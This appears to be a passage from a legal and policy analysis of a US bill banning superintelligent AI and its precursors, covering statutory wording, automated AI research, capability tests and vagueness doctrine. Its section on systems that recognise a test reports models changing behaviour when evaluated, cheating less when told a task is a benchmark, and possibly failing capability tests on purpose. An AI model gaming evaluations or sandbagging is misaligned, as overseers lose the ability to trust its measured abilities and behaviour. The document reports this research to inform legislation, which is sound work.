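The evidence is strongest for hacking and deception, where the conduct took place outside any staged test of honesty, and weakest for weapons. Viruses that infect bacteria can't make a person ill, and "uplift" has to be measured against what someone could do without the AI. California's SB 53 accounts for this by excluding help that is available elsewhere in similar form.

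Read literally, some of the traits also describe harmless software. Libratus, a program that beat four professional poker players in 2017, won partly by bluffing, so it had the capacity to deceive humans. A spam filter that retrains itself every night on the messages its users report modifies its own functions. A prosecutor would probably ignore both, but the bill's wording does not protect their owners. The bill's temporary pause has a size limit of 10²⁵ operations, and the drafters could apply the same limit to the precursor ban.

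The verbs are also broad. "Possess" covers anyone who has downloaded a model with a listed trait, including a student with a copy on a university server, and "fund" covers investors. But the ban on deploying a system "internally" fixes a serious gap in the state laws, because California didn't require OpenAI to publish a report on the unreleased research model involved in the July break-in. S. 5493 would cover such a model from the start of its development.

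The sponsors have described the precursors in two ways that are hard to reconcile. Casar presents them as grounds for a ban. According to Stan, the sponsors' section-by-section summary treats self-modification only as a warning sign to monitor. The outline likewise gave the new Department of Artificial Intelligence the job of supervising the removal of dangerous abilities. If possessing a system with such an ability is already a crime, a company that reported one to the department would be admitting to that crime. A clause protecting developers who report a trait promptly and stop using the system would let the precursors serve as both grounds for a ban and warning signs.

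The permanent precursor ban could also defeat the rest of the bill. The pause on advanced AI would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and companies could then apply for charters. But most of the strongest models would still display at least one listed trait, so the department could hardly approve them.

### How far AI research is already automated

The first precursor matters most because AI companies are openly pursuing it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* calls AI research an especially consequential field in which to use AI. Whether current models have this trait depends on whether they must "automate" AI research or only "greatly accelerate" it.

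According to Schlangen, the evaluation group METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development.

If the earlier pace was 1, the new pace is 2, and AI supplied more than half of the increase, then the pace without AI would have been below 1.5. AI therefore made progress more than a third faster than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that the contributions simply add up, and they may not. Lawyers could argue about whether a third faster counts as "greatly". Doubling the pace probably does, but AI may not have supplied the whole increase.

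In figures from September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. The estimate is therefore rough, though a sixfold error would still leave a large change in half a year.

Whether 26 per cent counts as automating "the process" is unclear. We say that a car factory has automated welding even though people still do the painting. By that reasoning, AI has automated part of AI research and the trait is present. But "the process of artificial intelligence research and development" could also mean the whole process, from choosing a question to training the next model. On this reading, no current system qualifies as long as people choose the goals and check the results. Under the rule of lenity, an American court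 would lean towards the second reading of "automate", so prosecutors would have to rely on "greatly accelerate".

Older systems are a bigger problem for the broad reading than for the narrow one. In 2016 Google researchers used one neural network to design others, automating a step that engineers had done by hand. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system built on its Gemini models, found a faster way to do one calculation used in training Gemini, which cut the training time by 1 per cent. Both systems automated part of AI research without greatly accelerating it.

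The sponsors seem to prefer the broad reading. In their September press release introducing the bill, they said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This statement wouldn't prove in court that a particular model has the trait, but it would help a prosecutor argue that Congress expected the words to cover models like those on sale in 2026.

### Objections to the Sanders–Casar text

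Schlangen mainly objects that, by the sponsors' own description, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies have already built. The sponsors could accept this, since they cite what current models can do as a reason for the ban, and a definition isn't over-inclusive if it covers what its drafters meant to ban. But Casar's other statements suggest that this definition is over-inclusive. He said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited by possible medical breakthroughs. A model that understands biology well enough to find new drugs will often know enough to help design a biological weapon, so under the uplift trait the bill could ban the systems he hopes for.

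The phrase "could lead to" is a worse fault. Many traits of AI systems could lead to superintelligence, including long-term memory and the ability to plan or write code. If the six listed traits are only examples, almost any advance becomes a precursor. A court might limit the phrase to traits similar to those listed, as commentators did with ENMOD's list of earthquakes and cyclones, but then the scope of a criminal ban would depend on which traits a judge considers similar. The Chemical Weapons Convention also backs its lists with a general rule, but that rule exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, and S. 5493 seems to have no equivalent exemption for precursors. The simplest fix would be to make the list complete and let the new department add to it by published rule.

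Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition that a supporter started on 10 September, answers general complaints about vagueness with two points it credits to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and by the time anyone can prove that a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act. Both points are right, and they justify giving experts the power to decide. They are a weaker defence of the criminal ban, because a company might learn what the words mean only at its trial.

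Schlangen also objects that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the bill and has no definition. The missing definition matters much less here than it would in a bill that banned recursive self-improvement by name, because the first precursor covers much of what the term describes without using it.

He also criticises the criminal penalties, which apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. A person is reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Developers often can't tell which abilities a model will have until they have trained it, and a law that punished only intention would reward them for not checking. Yet every large developer now knows that its next model will probably be able to deceive people, so under this bill, starting a training run could be reckless. The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum with the penalties for unlawfully developing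 nuclear weapons. But American law defines an atomic weapon by its principal purpose, and nobody builds one through carelessness. The penalties would fit better if the law punished recklessness about superintelligence itself but, for the lesser traits, imprisoned only people who ignore an order to stop.

Other objections concern the policy more than the wording. Casar said some people in the technology industry have resisted a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". The bill would also direct the government to seek agreements abroad. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Several employees at AI companies have endorsed the bill,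 including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was not speaking for his employer. Their statements support a ban on superintelligence, but they could still want a better definition of it.

### Wording a narrow ban on self-improvement

On 6 November, the day after METR's estimate, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he said that a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an important priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to S. 5493. That bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors can change the wording if they reintroduce it.

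A narrow bill could keep the first precursor and drop the rest, or it could regulate what a company does instead of what its model can do. The table applies four possible wordings to four situations. In the first, an engineer reviews and accepts AI-written training code. The second is AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training. In the third, AI agents design, train and test each new model, and a manager approves every generation with a click. The fourth is the same as the third, but without a manager's approval.

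| Possible wording | Reviewed code | AlphaEvolve | Loop with a click | Loop without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one may possess AI able to automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Inside, if the model is capable enough | Unclear | Inside | Inside |
| No one may let AI develop its successor without human approval of each generation | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| No one may use AI to make AI research more than twice as fast as it would be without AI | Inside, if the total gain is large enough | Outside | Probably inside | Probably inside |
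| No one may spend more than a tenth of its research compute on experiments chosen by AI | Outside | Probably outside | Inside | Inside |

The first wording ignores how people use the model, so a hospital that owned a capable general-purpose model would break the law even if it used the model only to write letters. The wording does have the advantage of applying before any self-improvement loop begins.

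The second definition describes the feared process most directly, but it has the same problem that arises with autonomous weapons, where an officer who glances at a list of targets has formally intervened. Requiring the person to understand the changes would help, but the requirement would become harder to meet as AI-written research became harder to follow. The law would then slow research to the speed at which people could understand it, which supporters of a ban might consider its main advantage.

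The third wording uses the quantity that worries Casar, and METR has shown that outsiders can estimate it, at least roughly. But the rule depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe, so a company couldn't be sure from week to week whether it was breaking the law. The wording could work as a trigger for an investigation.

The fourth definition is technical, and developers could use their own logs to check whether it applies. The figure of a tenth is arbitrary, like the thresholds for training compute. A company could also evade the rule by having a person sign a list of experiments that an AI wrote. But to make this look convincing, the person would have to read the list and reject some of the experiments, which would restore part of the supervision the law was meant to protect.

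Drafters should avoid the word "self". A company could use one model to improve a second and the second to improve the first, and a defence lawyer would say that neither had improved itself. CSET's phrase, AI "contributing to the development of even more capable AI", covers this case. "Recursive" is also risky, because it suggests that the improved system must make the next improvement. If each generation took three months, a ban that required proof of two rounds of improvement would apply only after six months.

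The draft treaty goes further by restricting research into better AI methods whether people or machines do it, so officials would not have to measure the AI's share of the work. But it would also ban much ordinary computer science, which would be hard to reconcile with Casar's hope for a skinny bill.

Casar described a ban that would last until people have better control of the situation, so a narrow bill needs a condition for ending the ban. The pause in S. 5493 would end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. This condition is easy to check but has little to do with control, since a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or end it by issuing weak rules. A condition tied to control would need a test of whether a developer's staff can inspect and stop the research its AI is doing.

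## Deciding whether a particular system meets the definition

If Congress enacted the Sanders–Casar bill, which covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular system does so. This would be harder than the task facing the delegates who banned blinding lasers, because AI has many tests but no agreed scale. Eye doctors already had a scale, and the delegates argued about whether blindness started at 20/200 or somewhere else on it.

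To decide whether a system meets a legal definition, an examiner has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, the tools and instructions to give it, and the pass mark. The law also has to say whose finding counts. Lawyers could contest each of these choices, and a different choice can reverse the result.

### Tasks, tools and repeated attempts

*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) reports how six leading models did on 85 visual puzzles, such as counting tangled loops. GPT-5.5 did best, solving nine (10.6 per cent), while three people averaged 96.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5, which does very well at reasoning and coding, solved 3.5 per cent. If a law's task list contained mostly puzzles like these, none of the six models would come close to meeting the definition. A list of exam questions and coding exercises might give the opposite result. Results from three people would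 also be weak evidence in court of what humans can do.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers, who work at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly. When a family counted only if the model was right on every variant and every repeat, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent. When one success in repeated tries was enough, those five scored 100 per cent.

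With a pass mark of 95 per cent, the same models would pass or fail depending on how the examiner counted. Much of the gap arises because random errors add up over repeated attempts. A model that errs at random on 3 per cent of questions will get four in a row right 89 per cent of the time, but sixteen in a row only 61 per cent of the time. A law that sets a pass mark also has to state the number of attempts.

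The number of successes a system needs across repeated trials to meet the definition depends on how dangerous the capability is. A model that breaks into a hospital's network once in four tries is dangerous, so a single success should be enough in a hacking test. A claim that a system outperforms people at office work requires consistent success, because an employer can't rely on a clerk who is right three times in four. But people also make mistakes, so a fair comparison would have them repeat the tasks the same number of times.

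Some features of Kelly and colleagues' exam suit their purpose but would distort a legal finding. They built a family around a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four attempts, so the exam concentrates on known weaknesses. They also barred outside tools, because they wanted to measure the model itself. Users would let the model run programs, and image-processing software routinely counts separate shapes in an image. Tests used to enforce a ban on dangerous systems should allow the tools that users would give those systems.

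The answer key can be wrong as well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an earlier test of specialist knowledge, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or made no physical sense. A system that answered all 99 correctly would have scored about 84 per cent.

### Turning an educated adult into a score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It gives 10 points to each of ten broad abilities, taken from the theory behind most modern intelligence tests. Each ability is divided into smaller tasks. Geometry, for example, is worth two points and planning one. A system that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

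GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Each area was marked out of 10. GPT-5 got 10 each for mathematics and for reading and writing, 9 for general knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, memory retrieval and vision, 3 for speed, and 0 for storing new long-term memories.

The score sheet can't show whether GPT-5 meets a definition until someone sets a pass mark. The table uses four different pass marks. Its last column is for a hypothetical GPT-5 with an added memory module good enough for full marks on storage.

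| Pass mark | GPT-5 as scored | GPT-5 with a perfect memory module |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks in all ten abilities | Fails (2 of 10) | Fails (3 of 10) |
| At least half marks in most abilities | Fails (5 of 10) | Passes (6 of 10) |
| Average above 50 per cent | Passes (57) | Passes (67) |
| Geometric mean above 50 per cent | Fails (0) | Passes (61) |

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) favours this general approach because a plain average lets strong abilities make up for failed ones. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their total can be misleading. A system that stores no memories could score 90 yet be crippled by a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. They also accept that other weights would be reasonable and that graders may disagree.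 The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64* gave GPT-5 a score of 58.

In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores for only these two models. Assessments of newer systems use other criteria and disagree. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* says that OpenAI's Astra meets the definition of AGI that Forrester had published 13 months earlier. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* describes another published scale that rates current systems as "emerging" AGI but not yet "competent".

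*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the educated-adult approach highly for naming its comparison group and using population norms, which a statute could copy. But the scale stops at 100, so it can't measure how far a system exceeds people. Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence separately, as greatly exceeding humans in "virtually all domains of interest", and offer no score for it.

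### Systems that recognise a test

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, note that models often say they recognise an evaluation, guess at its purpose and occasionally change their behaviour in response. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

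Noticing a test matters only if the model then acts differently. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, where signs of test awareness inside the model were connected to a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company said almost nothing about the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

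Two experiments point in opposite directions on how testing affects a model's behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57 to 53. peralice calls the result tentative. Hsu and Arnesen compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test changed little, but naming the right or wrong purpose moved its score substantially, in opposite directions.

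Test awareness may have made Fable 5.2 look more honest than it is and the OpenAI researchers' six models look less careful than they are, so an examiner can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. Comparing test results with records of real use would help, but only for systems already in use. Such records may also become harder to rely on. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

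These experiments concern behaviour, but a test of ability has the same weakness if a model recognises the test and does badly on purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that companies sometimes inflate scores by training on questions like those in the test. Under a ban, a company that could be prosecuted for a high score would instead have reason to withhold tools from the model or train it to fail. So a high score is good evidence of an ability, once examiners have checked that the model didn't see the answers in training, but a low score is weak evidence that the ability is missing.

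### What a system could become

The first outline of the Sanders–Casar bill also covered a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the listed abilities. The phrase addresses abilities that a test of the existing system would miss. For example, a test of DeepSeek's V3 would have missed the reasoning skill that R1, built from V3, gained through modest further training.

The phrase would be hard to apply to GPT-5, which lacks long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this memory might come as an add-on module that continually adjusts a model's weights. In the table above, adding such a module changes the verdict at two of the four pass marks. At those two marks, the outline's coverage of GPT-5 in 2025 would have depended on whether anyone could easily build the module, which was an open research question.

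A definition that covers systems to which an ability could "easily" be added also needs to specify who would add it and with what budget. A company with ten thousand chips can make changes that a student with one chip can't. A drafter could instead cover any system to which a competent team could add the ability using, say, 1 per cent of the original training compute. Examiners could then test a system by trying to add the ability within that limit, though one team's failure wouldn't prove that another competent team would fail.

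The phrase also has an effect its drafters may not have wanted. If someone publishes a better training method next year, every model the method can improve becomes easy to modify, and a university could be in breach because of a file it downloaded legally and never modified.

### Regulators, panels, developers and courts

When tests are this uncertain, the outcome often depends on who decides and who has to prove what. In an American criminal trial, the Constitution requires the prosecution to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. A defence lawyer could raise most of the problems above, and a careful jury would often have to acquit.

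A legislature can't make the accused prove that a model is not superintelligent, but it can change what the crime is. Under American drug law, a company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Selling it without approval is the offence, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the medicine is dangerous. An AI law built this way would put the burden of proof on the developer at the licensing stage, much as the EU does when a developer disputes the presumption that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer would then lose every case that the tests leave open. If the standard of proof were high, harmless models would stay off the market, because hardly anyone can prove that an ability is absent.

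A regulator can instead designate a system by naming it in a published order, which makes possessing it an offence from then on. Everyone can read the order before they risk prison. Drug law offers a precedent here too, since the US attorney general can temporarily ban a new substance without the usual procedure. The Supreme Court upheld this power in 1991. But the regulator has to know the system exists, and a government may hesitate to designate the product of a company it favours.

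An expert panel knows more than a jury and can work faster than a court. But its members may have ties to the companies they judge, and the panel still needs a definition to apply.

### The AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI tried several of these methods on a single term, AGI. Under the partnership that began in 2019, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from there. OpenAI's charter described AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI had also said that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI, which let one party decide whether an event that would benefit it had occurred.

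According to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed by 2023 that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Accountants can check past profits, but deciding whether a system is "able to generate" them still requires a forecast. Profit is also a different thing from intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone earns billions without being generally intelligent.

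In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, the terms also set limits on compute if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build AGI before any declaration. The companies said in February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI had not changed.

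OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the test two months later, before the panel had to verify anything. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same.

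Two rich companies with excellent lawyers thus preferred dates to a test of capability. They could use dates because the clause only divided money and rights between them. A legislature that replaced "superintelligence" with a date would defeat the ban's purpose.

### Fair notice

American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to set the standard case by case. In 1926 the Supreme Court rejected an Oklahoma law that required certain employers to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid a range of rates, and it was unclear where a locality ended. "Human performance" has the same fault because it doesn't specify which humans.

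A 2015 case, *Johnson v. United States*, bears more closely on predictions about AI. A federal law gave longer sentences to people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and decide whether its risk was serious enough. The Supreme Court tried four times to apply this clause before striking it down. The Court saw no general problem with juries judging the risk of what a defendant had actually done.

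Under a ban on systems that exceed people at most tasks, examiners can run the actual system and test it. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit" and the bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence require a jury to imagine a system that nobody has built, which makes them more vulnerable to legal challenge.

A loose definition can survive a vagueness challenge if the law requires that the accused knew the relevant facts. In 1986 Congress banned drugs "substantially similar" to those already on its lists, so that chemists couldn't evade the law by altering a molecule. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that prosecutors must prove the seller knew the drug was illegal, or knew the features that made it so, and said this eased any concern about vagueness. The Sanders–Casar bill also punishes recklessness, so the government would have a weaker defense against a vagueness challenge. Courts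 allow somewhat looser wording in laws that govern businesses, since a company can take advice or ask the regulator what a rule means, but they are stricter when the penalty is prison.

European judges are more tolerant of vague definitions than American judges. In 1996 the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a French supermarket manager convicted of selling products, including vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. He argued that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague. The judges disagreed, holding that a professional can be expected to take legal advice about the risks of his trade. That court's rulings bind Britain, so the British bill's test of whether a system could render human authorities ineffective might survive a challenge that would defeat it in the United States.
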